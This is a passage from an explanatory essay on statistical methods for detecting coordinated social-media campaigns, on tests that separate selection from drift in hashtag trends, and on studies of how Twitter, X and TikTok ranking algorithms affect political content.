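Detection is easy above the lower of the two tests' thresholds. Suppose a consultancy runs 100 of the 10,000 accounts that discuss train fares. The two expressions for μ_IT come to 0.31 and 1.41, so detection is impossible below about 0.31. The spectral test begins to work at 1.01 and the sum test at 1.43, so detection is easy above about 1.01.

Between 0.31 and 1.01, the analyst could try checking every possible group of 100 accounts, but there are more than 10²⁴¹ of them. This search is known to work only above 0.43. Between 0.31 and 0.43, nobody has proved whether any test works.

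An analyst looking into a new hashtag won't know k or μ, but can use the boundaries to interpret a search that finds nothing. If a platform runs both fast tests on those 10,000 accounts and neither raises an alarm, it can't rule out 100 coordinating accounts with a μ of 0.8.

### Combining several kinds of behavior

A campaign may leave traces in its hashtags, links, replies and reposts. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 detection methods on 26 known operations. Methods that used a single behavior did well only if the campaign relied on that behavior. For example, those that counted shared retweets failed on Iranian campaigns.

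In theory, combining M kinds of behavior lowers every boundary by a factor of √M. If the same group coordinates equally strongly in each, adding a pair's M scores multiplies the average signal by M but the noise by only √M, because random highs and lows partly cancel. With seven kinds of behavior, the consultancy's 100 accounts would become easy to detect at a μ of 0.38 instead of 1.01. A μ of 0.2 would be undetectable in any one behavior but detectable, with enough computing power, in all seven together.

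Iannucci and colleagues combined seven behaviors for the same 26 operations and gained less than the theory predicts. The formula assumes that every pair can be compared on all seven behaviors, but most pairs that shared any behavior shared only one or two, and the average was typically 1.34. Different members of an operation were also active in different behaviors, so combining them mixed strong signals with weak ones. No operation was easy to detect in the combined data unless it was already easy to detect in at least one behavior.

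### Four versions of ordinary timing

All these scores depend on what the null model treats as ordinary. The researchers tried four, which differ in how they redraw the times of posts:

- **Uniform-modality** spreads posts evenly over the whole period in which anyone in the data showed that behavior.
- **Uniform-account** spreads each account's posts evenly between that account's own first and last post.
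- **Account-activity** keeps the date of each post and picks a new hour based on the account's daily habits.
- **Item-virality** picks new times from the moments when anyone used the same item.

Two commuters who both post on the way to work will look suspicious under the first two models but not under the third. If both are reacting to the railway's announcement, only the fourth model fully accounts for that. But the fourth can also miss a real campaign. If the consultancy's accounts all post #FreezeFares at eight o'clock and produce much of the hashtag's traffic, the model treats eight o'clock as a time when the hashtag happened to be popular.

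The data came from *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024), which matched accounts that a platform had tied to 16 state actors with ordinary accounts that used the same hashtags on the same dates. The last column below gives the F1 score of a spectral method for picking out suspected members. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation with the share of the operation's accounts that the method flags.

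| Null model | Typical average score, ordinary pairs | Average score, operation's pairs | Tables where detection is easy | Median F1, single behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 0.055 | 3.43 | 84% | 0.36 |
| Uniform-account | 0.021 | 2.57 | 81% | 0.40 |
| Account-activity | 0.005 | 0.73 | 54% | 0.24 |
| Item-virality | −0.002 | 0.37 | 36% | 0.18 |

The ordinary pairs should average 0. The two uniform models do worst on this but best at finding the operations, because almost any similarity in timing counts as suspicious under them. The item-virality model comes closest to 0, but this is partly an artifact of the many items in the data that had only two users. If each account used such an item once, a random redraw can never produce a longer delay than the real one, so the p-value is always 1.

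The theory predicted where the spectral method would succeed. The method's median F1 was between 0.39 and 0.48, depending on the null model, where detection should have been easy, and at most 0.04 where it should have been hard or impossible. Its best overall result was 0.40, barely higher than the 0.39 of the best of the 20 earlier methods. The comparison is imperfect because both evaluations used the correct answers. The researchers gave the spectral method the number of members to look for, and they scored each earlier method on whichever of its clusters best matched the operation.

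### Five thousand accounts that barely coordinate

An operator can make each account less conspicuous by spreading the work over more accounts, but this also creates more pairs. A campaign with 5,000 accounts among 100,000 has about 12.5 million pairs, compared with 4,950 for the group of 100, so even a tiny rise in their scores adds up. Both μ_IT and μ_sum fall to about 0.0057, so there is no range where detection is possible but hard. At that level, 5.1 percent of the campaign's pairs have a p-value below 0.05, compared with 5 percent of independent pairs.

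Detection begins to be possible at this point, but the evidence is still weak. The campaign raises the total of all the scores by one standard deviation, and chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 16 percent of the time. A rise of three standard deviations would require a μ of about 0.017.

Known fast methods for identifying a campaign's members need a signal around μ_spec, which here is 0.063, or 11 times the level needed to detect the campaign. Between those two levels, a platform could have good evidence that some of the 100,000 accounts were coordinating without knowing which ones to remove.

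More seriously, these boundaries assume a perfect null model. Under three of the four models, pairs of ordinary accounts typically averaged between 0.005 and 0.055, so they looked roughly as coordinated as this campaign would, or up to ten times more so. In the sum test, an error of 0.005 in each of the 5 billion pairs raises the total by 25 million, while a campaign at the boundary raises it by about 71,000.

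Iannucci and colleagues' figures imply that an imperfect null model limits the detection of large, faint campaigns more than random noise does, though the researchers don't draw this conclusion themselves. Noise averages out as the analyst adds accounts, whereas an error in the null model shifts the scores of many pairs in the same direction. To correct for it, the analyst would need to know the average score of ordinary pairs to within about 0.00001. But under the account-activity model alone, that average ranged from −0.006 to 0.28 across operations and behaviors, so the analyst can't simply reuse a figure from one dataset in another.

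The group of 100 is less vulnerable to this problem. When it becomes easy to detect, its pairs have an average score of about 1, 18 times the highest of those typical background scores.

### Dense groups nearly everywhere

Iannucci and colleagues found significantly dense groups in almost every table, whether or not those groups were the operation. A group is significantly dense when its pairs of accounts have unusually high scores.

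Under the account-activity model, for example, detection should have been impossible in 51 tables. In 47 of them, a search still found a group significantly denser than those it found after the researchers shuffled the scores. Only 15 of these groups contained significantly more of the operation's accounts than a random group of the same size would.

Combining all seven behaviors did not solve this. The groups found by the spectral method were then mostly ordinary accounts. The median share belonging to the operation was 4 to 22 percent, depending on the null model. Pairs of accounts in these groups typically scored 1.5 to 3.8 times as high as the operation's own pairs. An analyst who reported the densest group as the campaign would usually have accused the wrong people.

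Some of these groups may really have been coordinating. Seckin and colleagues warn that their ordinary accounts could include some such as spammers who promote cryptocurrency. A method that flagged the spammers would be right about coordination, but it would be scored as wrong because they are labeled as ordinary.

### Learning only from campaigns that got caught

A larger bias probably works in the other direction, making detection methods look better than they are. The labeled operations are the ones a platform noticed, so they may be unusually clumsy. "Of course, only detected campaigns can be analyzed," says Baoning Gong, a researcher quoted in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026).

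Platforms miss even crude fakes. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought likes, comments and other engagement from commercial sellers. They identified about 30,000 fake accounts behind it and checked five weeks later which were gone. VKontakte had removed 96 percent and X 82 percent, but TikTok only 4 percent. The average across seven platforms was 50.4 percent. A state's better-disguised accounts would presumably be harder to catch.

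The way researchers collect ordinary accounts' posts can also make it too easy to tell operation accounts from ordinary ones. Seckin and colleagues had the full history of each operation account, often covering years, but at most 100 posts from an ordinary account on each date they sampled. Suppose two accounts use a hashtag half an hour apart. Under the uniform-account model, random timing would bring them that close about 4 percent of the time if both records cover the same single day, but only about once in 26,000 tries if both cover the same three years. The model can therefore separate operation accounts from ordinary ones partly by the length of their records.

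Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the two crudest null models worked best for finding the operations because of this, or because the platform tends to catch careless operators. Accounts that imitated the daily rhythms of ordinary users would be harder to find, but the data may include few of them.

Filtering removes more of the difficult cases. Silva and colleagues' activity filter kept only 227 of the 2,519 accounts in one Iranian operation. We can therefore learn little from their results about the other 2,292, and a diffuse campaign might consist almost entirely of such accounts.

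Researchers can avoid these biases by adding an invented campaign to real data, so that they know exactly who belongs to it. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) added campaigns of 5 to 20 fictional channels, written by an AI model, to records from up to 195 real Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. Nothing was posted on Telegram. A test for channels posting within the same two minutes ranked campaign channels above ordinary ones at least 95 percent of the time when the campaign channels posted within five minutes of each other. When the campaign channels spread their posts over six hours, the test did about as well as guessing.

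A test that compared the meaning of posts worked better. It ranked campaign channels above ordinary ones almost perfectly when each campaign channel published four campaign posts a day, even if they used different words or languages. When each published only one a day and the claims were vaguer, the ten channels ranked most suspicious included, on average, no more than one campaign channel. In the hardest version, catching 80 percent of the campaign channels meant wrongly flagging 16.6 percent of the ordinary ones. The test wrongly flagged about 30 percent of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics but none of the eight Israeli channels.

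Invented campaigns have their own biases. These channels had only two weeks of history, while a real operator may use accounts that are years old and change tactics after some disappear.

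## Testing whether a trend reflects selection or chance

The methods for finding coordinated accounts rely on records of who posted what and when. Another approach tracks the words being spread instead of the accounts. Suppose people who oppose the fare increase use several hashtags, including #FreezeFares, #CapFares and #FairFares. These are variants, meaning alternatives that do the same job. If #FreezeFares keeps gaining on the others, the cause may be chance, or it may be a consistent advantage, which researchers call selection whether or not anyone is deliberately selecting it.

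Comparing hashtag variants helps rule out the news as an explanation. The railway's announcement gives more people a reason to complain, but no obvious reason to prefer one of these hashtags to another. If #FreezeFares gains a larger share of the posts about fares, the announcement alone probably doesn't explain it.

### Copying at random

The null model for chance is the neutral model, in which no variant has an advantage. In the best-known version, the Wright–Fisher model from genetics, each of today's posts copies the hashtag of a post picked at random from yesterday's. A hashtag with 20 percent of yesterday's posts will have about 20 percent of today's, but chance typically shifts its share by 4 percentage points if there are 100 posts a day, or 0.4 points if there are 10,000. Tomorrow's copying starts from today's share, so the shifts accumulate and the share has no tendency to return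 to 20 percent. This process, called drift, can greatly raise or lower a hashtag's share over time.

Nobody believes that people choose at random, but O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017) note in *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* that patterns in whole populations often look as if they did. For example, *Neutral Theory for competing attention in social networks* (2020) reports that a neutral model predicts the number of different hashtags active on Twitter quite well.

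A good match with the neutral model doesn't rule out selection, especially if the data are incomplete. When O'Dwyer and Kandler studied a full set of Australian baby names, the popular names fitted the neutral model but the rare ones did not. A bias against new names explained the whole set better. An analyst who looks only at trending hashtags could miss selection in the same way.

### The Price equation

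The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, divides the change in an average into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is a trait of a post, such as the number of words in its slogan, and w is the number of copies the post gets, with an average of w̄. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if posts with more of the trait get more copies. Δz is the change in the trait when someone copies the post, and E is the average over all the original posts.

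Suppose half the posts have a four-word slogan and half have an eight-word one, so the average length is six words. Each short slogan is copied three times and each long one once. If people copy exactly, the average among the copies falls to five, and that one-word drop is the first part of the equation. If people also leave out a word each time they copy, the average falls to four, and the extra drop is the second part. The equation separates the effect of some slogans being copied more often from that of people changing them.

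Biologists usually call the first part of the equation selection, but it also includes luck. If the short slogans got more copies by accident, the covariance would be the same. Nettle, who has helped apply the equation to culture, warns in *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017) that some cultural cases resemble genetics much more closely than others.

### The frequency increment test

To separate selection from chance, we need to know how much a hashtag's share of posts would change by chance alone. This depends on the effective population size, N, which is hard to know online. One user with many followers can set off thousands of copies, so a hashtag with 10,000 posts a day may fluctuate as much as the model predicts for 100. A large rise could therefore come from strong selection, or from chance if the effective N is small.

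Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, found a way around this for genes. Their frequency increment test rescales each change in a variant's share:

Y = (vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁) ÷ √(2vᵢ₋₁(1 − vᵢ₋₁)(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁))

Here vᵢ is the share at time tᵢ. The bottom of the fraction allows for the fact that drift moves a share further over a longer time, and further when the share is near one half than when it is near 0 or 1. Under drift, the values of Y have an average of zero and a variance of 1/N. The test estimates the variance from the values themselves, so the analyst doesn't need to know N. A t-test then checks whether their average is too far from zero to be luck:

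t = average Y ÷ (standard deviation of Y ÷ √number of increments)

The table applies this to two invented slogans that both rise from 20 to 41 percent of posts in six days.

| Day | Steady slogan: share | Y | Erratic slogan: share | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | | 0.20 | |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.071 | 0.31 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.050 | 0.24 | −0.107 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.096 | 0.38 | 0.232 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.045 | 0.30 | −0.117 |
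| 6 | 0.41 | 0.074 | 0.41 | 0.170 |

For the steady slogan, Y has an average of 0.067 and a standard deviation of 0.020, so t is about 7.4. Five increments give 4 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.002. The erratic slogan has a slightly higher average, 0.074, but a standard deviation of 0.171. Its t is only about 1.0, with a p-value of 0.39, because a slogan that swings this much could easily have ended up at 41 percent by luck.

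The test therefore detects steady pressure but can miss a sudden push. Suppose the consultancy switches on all its accounts on the second day, so that the slogan jumps to 41 percent and stays there. One value of Y is then positive and the other four are zero, which makes t exactly 1 however big the jump was. The test assumes that the values of Y follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and an analyst who checks this assumption should at least notice a problem.

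Feder and colleagues note that the test also needs at least three measurements and loses power if a variant takes over so quickly that most later measurements show no change. It needs large samples too. In simulations, it worked well with 500 individuals per measurement but became too conservative with 100 or fewer. When they applied it to viruses evolving in heat, with samples of ten or fewer, it flagged only one mutation, although most were probably beneficial.

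### Thirty-six English verbs

Records of language go back much further than records of hashtags. In *Evolutionary forces in language change* (2016), an early version of a 2017 Nature paper, Ahern, Newberry and colleagues applied the test to 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck." They counted about 700,000 uses in American texts from 1810 to 2009.

The test flagged six verbs at a p-value below 0.05. Four of them were moving toward the irregular form ("dove," "woke," "lit" and "snuck"), although linguists had expected regular forms to replace irregular ones. The other two, "weaved" and "smelled," were replacing irregular forms. Drift alone could explain the changes in the remaining 30 verbs, including "burned" and "spilled." Ahern and colleagues also showed that drift can produce an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, rises rapidly and levels off, once researchers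 group the data into periods. Linguists had often taken that shape as a sign of selection.

With 36 tests, about two verbs would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance even if none were under selection. But the grouping of years was a bigger problem. Ahern and colleagues had used periods of different lengths, so that each contained about the same number of uses. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with 13 groupings. In most of them, between three and seven verbs passed, which supports the finding that drift could explain most of the changes, though the verbs that passed varied. "Sneak" passed in almost every grouping with periods of varying length and in none with periods of fixed length. Only "light," "smell," "sneak" and "wake" passed in most groupings.

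Averaging the erratic slogan's shares over pairs of days gives 0.255, 0.31 and 0.355. This removes the swings and lowers the p-value from 0.39 to 0.08. An analyst who tried several groupings and reported the most striking one could make drift look like selection.

The test's result also depends on the dates chosen. Karjus and colleagues constructed a series that rose under selection and then fell because selection switched to a rival. The test indicated drift over the whole period but detected selection when applied to either half alone. A hashtag that a campaign promoted for a week and then dropped could show the same pattern.

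In *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) used a method that doesn't require changes to be normally distributed. The method fits the Wright–Fisher model to the data with and without selection, and measures how much selection improves the fit. It then simulates 1,000 histories of pure drift to see how often chance alone would produce an improvement that large. They tried three groupings of the same 36 verbs, and the older test's assumption of normality failed in 27.8 percent of cases.

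The newer method identified ten verbs as the most likely to be under selection. Only three of these, "light," "wake" and "smell," were among the original six. The ten also included "burn" and "spill," which the first study had described as consistent with drift. These tests are more reliable for a large group of trends than for any single one, which is a problem for an analyst who wants to know about only #FreezeFares.

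### When popularity is the advantage

Under frequency-dependent selection, a variant's advantage depends on how common it is, rather than on the variant itself. Under neutral copying, a hashtag with 20 percent of posts gets about 20 percent of the copies. It might get 25 percent if people like to join whatever is trending, or 15 percent if they are tired of seeing it.

Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, estimated how the growth of a baby name depends on how common it already is. In the United States, names given to about 1 in 10,000 babies tended to grow by 1.4 percent a year, while names given to more than 1 in 100 shrank by 1.6 percent. France, Norway and the Netherlands showed a similar pattern. Earlier studies that looked only at how common different names were could not reject the neutral model, but records of how their popularity changed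 over time made it easy to reject.

Rare dog breeds gained popularity faster than common ones, by as much as 16 percent a year, but buyers may not have chosen them for their rarity. Newberry and Plotkin simulated buyers who simply preferred newer breeds and got the same pattern, because new breeds start out rare.

A preference for popular things is more likely to mislead someone looking for a hidden operator. If #FreezeFares gets ahead by luck and people then favor it because it is ahead, it could rise steadily enough for the frequency increment test to indicate selection. Songs that became hits in only some of Salganik and colleagues' eight worlds had this kind of early luck.

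### Tests on social media

Researchers have rarely used these methods on social media, and there seem to be no studies from 2025 or 2026 that apply the frequency increment test to it. Recent work on cultural selection mostly covers other subjects. *Statistical physics of language change inferred from time evolving maps* (2026) fits a Wright–Fisher model to language surveys, and *A Computational Model for Measuring Adaptability Among U.S. Farmers* (2026) models cultural change in American farming.

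The closest example is Youngblood, Stubbersfield and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity bias in the spread of voter fraud conspiracy theory tweets*, who studied people promoting claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. They built a simulation in which the chance of someone retweeting a particular tweet is proportional to:

Fᵃ × Tᵈ × Mᶜ ÷ ageᵍ

F is the number of retweets so far, T is the author's follower count, and M is the tweet's attractiveness. The exponents set how much each factor matters. For example, if a is above 1, users favor popular tweets more than in proportion to their popularity. The researchers ran the simulation with many exponents to find those that best reproduced the real distribution of retweets.

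The simulation matched the data best when attractiveness had a strong effect on retweets and earlier retweets had almost none. In a separate analysis, negative tweets got more retweets. But the simulation assigned attractiveness at random instead of measuring it, so attractiveness could stand for anything that consistently helped some tweets more than others. The results might have been similar if Twitter's ranking algorithm had been showing negative tweets to more people.

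Youngblood and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Carrignon and colleagues, which found that random copying explained the retweeting of both confirmed and debunked stories better than a preference for popular stories did. The study's model did not include attractiveness or follower counts, so it could not have detected their effects.

### What a positive result leaves open

Suppose #FreezeFares passes every test for selection. Commuters may prefer it to #CapFares or find it easier to remember. The ranking algorithm may be showing it to more people, or the consultancy may be posting it a little more each day. Guerrero Montero and colleagues warn that the strength of selection alone does not show what caused it. All four explanations predict a steady rise, so a positive test is about equally likely under each of them.

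Comparing many variants that differ in the suspected advantage can help narrow down the cause of a trend. Guerrero Montero and colleagues suspected that English speakers avoid past tenses that repeat a similar sound, such as "betted." Among verbs ending in a "d" or "t" sound, 9 of 19 were becoming more irregular, compared with 7 of 34 other verbs (p = 0.031). An analyst could similarly check whether short hashtags tend to beat long ones on subjects that no one has a motive to manipulate.

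Records of what users saw would help more. Suppose the platform showed #FreezeFares 100,000 times and 500 of those views led someone to post it, while it showed #CapFares 50,000 times and 250 views led to a post. Users adopted both at the same rate, 0.5 percent, so #FreezeFares led because it was shown more often. The algorithm or the consultancy could have caused the extra views, but a preference among the people who saw both hashtags could not. If many of the accounts posting #FreezeFares had never been shown it, they must have got it elsewhere, possibly from an operator's instructions.

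The analyst could also see how the hashtag does where the suspect has no influence. If the consultancy has accounts on only one platform, and #FreezeFares beats #CapFares just as steadily on three others, the consultancy is probably not the main cause. Feder and colleagues' test can pool changes from repeats of an experiment, as they did with yeast, and an analyst could try pooling platforms the same way. But platforms are not independent repeats, because people carry hashtags from one to another. The analyst would therefore need to check whether the hashtag began to gain on the other platforms before or after the consultancy started work.

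Even when we know who tried to steer an outcome, timing can help show how much they affected it. The Real Academia Española, which sets the rules of standard Spanish, reformed its spelling several times in the 18th and 19th centuries. Guerrero Montero and colleagues used only the frequency of old spellings in books to look for when selection against them changed. In all five sets of words they studied, they found a change within 12 years of the reform. But in two of the five, the old spelling was already disappearing quickly before the Academy acted. Although the Academy wanted to replace the old spellings and they did vanish, much of the change in those two cases would probably have happened without it.

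## Ranking algorithms as the optimizer

Platforms openly design ranking algorithms to pick posts that users will engage with, for example by liking or replying, so nobody disputes that these algorithms are optimizers. People disagree about whether the algorithms also steer politics, and whether anyone intends them to.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe the algorithm that Twitter used in April 2023. It predicted whether the user would engage with a post in any of ten ways, such as retweeting it, replying or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A simplified version with two kinds of engagement might score each post like this:

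score = weight of a like × chance of a like + weight of a reply × chance of a reply

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A calm post about fares has a 6 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.11. For an angry post, the chances are 3 percent and 2 percent, so it scores 0.23 and appears first. If engineers lowered the weight of a reply to 1, the calm post would appear first. An owner who wanted cheaper trains could instead add 0.2 to the score of every post with #FreezeFares. Either a high weight for replies or the owner's bonus could make the hashtag surge, but only the bonus would be intended to do so.

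### Three claims

People who say that "the algorithm" is steering politics may be making any of three claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The algorithm raises engagement | People whom researchers randomly assign to a ranked feed use the platform more than people with an unranked one |
| The ranking shifts politics or mood as a by-product | The same comparison for opinions or feelings, plus a record of how the ranking changed what people saw |
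| The owner tunes the ranking toward a political result | The algorithm shows one side's posts more than their predicted engagement can explain, and someone chose this |

The first claim has strong support. Milli and colleagues cite randomized experiments at Twitter in which the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform. The other two claims are harder to tell apart because both predict a political shift, so finding one is only weak evidence that the owner wanted it.

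Researchers usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. The chronological feed is a convenient baseline, but it isn't neutral because it favors people who post often.

### What the ranking added to Twitter feeds

Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about the tweets from both sets, mixed together in random order.

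The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones. If anger followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 percent of chronological tweets. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents.

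Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. A third feed, built from the tweets people said they valued most, contained less anger and hostility, though it may have shown people more of what they already agreed with. This suggests that the algorithm optimized for engagement even when that meant giving users somewhat less of what they said they wanted.

The same people rated both sets of tweets, so differences between people can't explain the results. But they rated each tweet immediately after reading it, so the results don't show whether weeks of such tweets would change their opinions.

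### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of Democrats and Republicans on X (formerly Twitter) for a week during the 2024 election campaign. An AI model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts with at least four.

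The researchers ran two experiments with 1,256 participants in total. In one, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. In the other, it added about 11 flagged posts a day on average, which raised exposure by 23 percent. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed in their original order.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with at least three years of change in American attitudes. But the 95 percent confidence intervals were wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first effect and from −4.79 to −0.17 for the second.

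Mood also changed, but more briefly. In surveys that appeared within the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 in one experiment and rose by about 5 in the other. By the final survey, neither experiment showed a significant difference in emotions.

This is good evidence that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show that X's own algorithm makes people more hostile than they would be without it, because the researchers tested a rule they had invented.

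The researchers found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked or reposted, though The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. If the effect is that small, a platform could remove much of the hostility that ranking produces as a by-product and lose little engagement. A company that knows this and does nothing has accepted the hostility, but isn't necessarily aiming for it. An owner who wanted hostility would keep it even if it reduced engagement.

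### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm X actually used. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about 85 percent said they had kept to their assigned feed all or most of the time.

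Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore compare people who switched in either direction with similar people who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (percentage points) | Effect of switching it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
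| Prioritized issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. Neither switch significantly changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Piccardi and colleagues, whose experiment changed people's exposure to hostile posts specifically, while this one changed the whole feed.

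The difference between the two columns may come from the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some began to follow those activists. Their posts would then appear in a chronological feed too, so switching the algorithm off would not undo its influence. This also complicates the audit by Milli and colleagues, because its chronological baseline may already have reflected earlier recommendations.

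The same mechanism could explain an older result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The experiment tested only the effect of switching the ranking algorithm off, but many people took the result to mean that feed algorithms had little political influence.

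Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to political content. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, these users were older and more likely to have a college education. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

### A conservative tilt without a plan

Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts were about 20 percent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were 3 percent more likely. This difference alone doesn't show that Elon Musk, who had bought the company less than a year earlier, had tuned the ranking to favor conservatives.

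But the tilt could also be a by-product of ranking by engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes, on average, as those in the chronological feed. If conservative posts were drawing more engagement in 2023, an algorithm that ranked by engagement without considering politics would have promoted them. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found a right-wing tilt when Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, long before Musk owned it. So Musk's ownership isn't needed to explain why a tilt exists, though he could have strengthened it.

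A better test would compare conservative and liberal posts with the same predicted engagement. If the algorithm predicts a 2 percent chance of a reply for both groups but shows one twice as often, something other than predicted replies must be affecting the ranking. Equal treatment would not fully rule out steering by the owner, because the algorithm learns its predictions from past behavior. If engineers had secretly boosted one side last year, that side's authors might have gained followers and likes that still raise their predicted engagement.

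### Musk's account in July 2024

A more specific accusation concerns July 13, 2024, when a gunman shot at Trump during a rally and Musk endorsed him. Graham and Andrejevic, two researchers in Australia, looked for a structural break, a date when the typical level of engagement changed abruptly. They first compared engagement with Musk's account to engagement with other prominent users' accounts, and then compared Republican-leaning accounts with Democratic-leaning ones.

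The study found a break around mid-July and suggested that X had made a platform-level change. The shift affected "all accounts under examination," according to the abstract quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*. The results also suggested that Musk's account and some Republican-leaning accounts had gained an advantage over the others.

The timing fits the news at least as well as it fits the idea that Musk ordered a change when he endorsed Trump. Gizmodo's *Researchers Claim to Pinpoint Exact Date When Elon's X Started Boosting* points out that the shooting happened the same day and gave people an obvious reason to read and share political posts. A rise across all the accounts could also come from a ranking change with no political purpose, or from a change in how X counts views.

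Comparing accounts helps only if the news would have affected them equally, and here it probably wouldn't have. The victim was a Republican candidate, so Republican commentators may have attracted more attention than Democratic ones. Musk had also just become part of the story.

The ratio of likes to views could provide another clue. Suppose Musk's posts had typically received 100,000 likes from 10 million views, or 1 percent. If the algorithm began pushing them to people who weren't interested, views might double while likes rose to only 120,000, lowering the ratio to 0.6 percent. If people had instead become more interested in Musk, the ratio should hold steady or rise. But a fall in the ratio wouldn't prove that anyone had intervened, because an ordinary ranking algorithm responds to extra likes by showing a post more widely, including to less interested people.

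Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* calls the findings preliminary and says it is an open question how far Musk used X to shape the election debate. Musk openly campaigned for Trump and owned the platform, which is independent evidence that he had a goal and the power to act on it. The break in engagement doesn't show that he used the ranking to pursue that goal.

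### China-sensitive subjects on TikTok

A similar dispute concerns TikTok, which belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance at the time. The Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) compared the number of posts with particular hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. A member of parliament pointed out in a Canadian hearing, recorded on openparliament.ca, that TikTok had recently used the same kind of comparison to defend itself against accusations of bias over Israel.

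Instagram had more users than TikTok, so the institute expected it to have 1.5 to 2 times as many posts on any subject. The ratios were a little over 2 to 1 for pop culture and American politics, but 11 to 1 for hashtags about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, 15 to 1 for Taiwan and 38 to 1 for Tibet. Hashtags supporting independence for Kashmir were far more common on TikTok, with more than 600 posts for every one on Instagram. The institute saw a "strong possibility" that TikTok was promoting or demoting content to suit the Chinese government.

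The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that these were all-time totals. Instagram began in 2010, but TikTok's international version began only in 2017. Suppose a subject attracted 300,000 Instagram posts before 2017 and 20,000 afterwards, compared with 10,000 on TikTok. The overall ratio would be 32 to 1, even though the ratio since 2017 was only 2 to 1. According to the Cato Institute, US searches for "Tibet" spiked in 2016, when the interest could have added posts to Instagram but TikTok's international version did not yet exist.

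This objection is weaker for subjects that became prominent later. Both platforms were well established by the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, yet Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics* reports 12 Instagram posts with #StandWithUkraine for every one on TikTok. TikTok's users were younger and may have cared about different subjects, which might explain some of that gap.

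India had banned TikTok but not Instagram, so the two platforms had very different users available to discuss Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. Reason adds that a bot operation could have posted the Kashmir hashtags without any help from TikTok. It also notes that ordinary political hashtags ranged from 19.4 Instagram posts per TikTok post for #Potus to 0.6 for #Trump2024. A ratio of 11 or 15 is therefore less unusual than the group averages suggest. Post counts also don't show how many people saw the posts, which is what a ranking algorithm controls.

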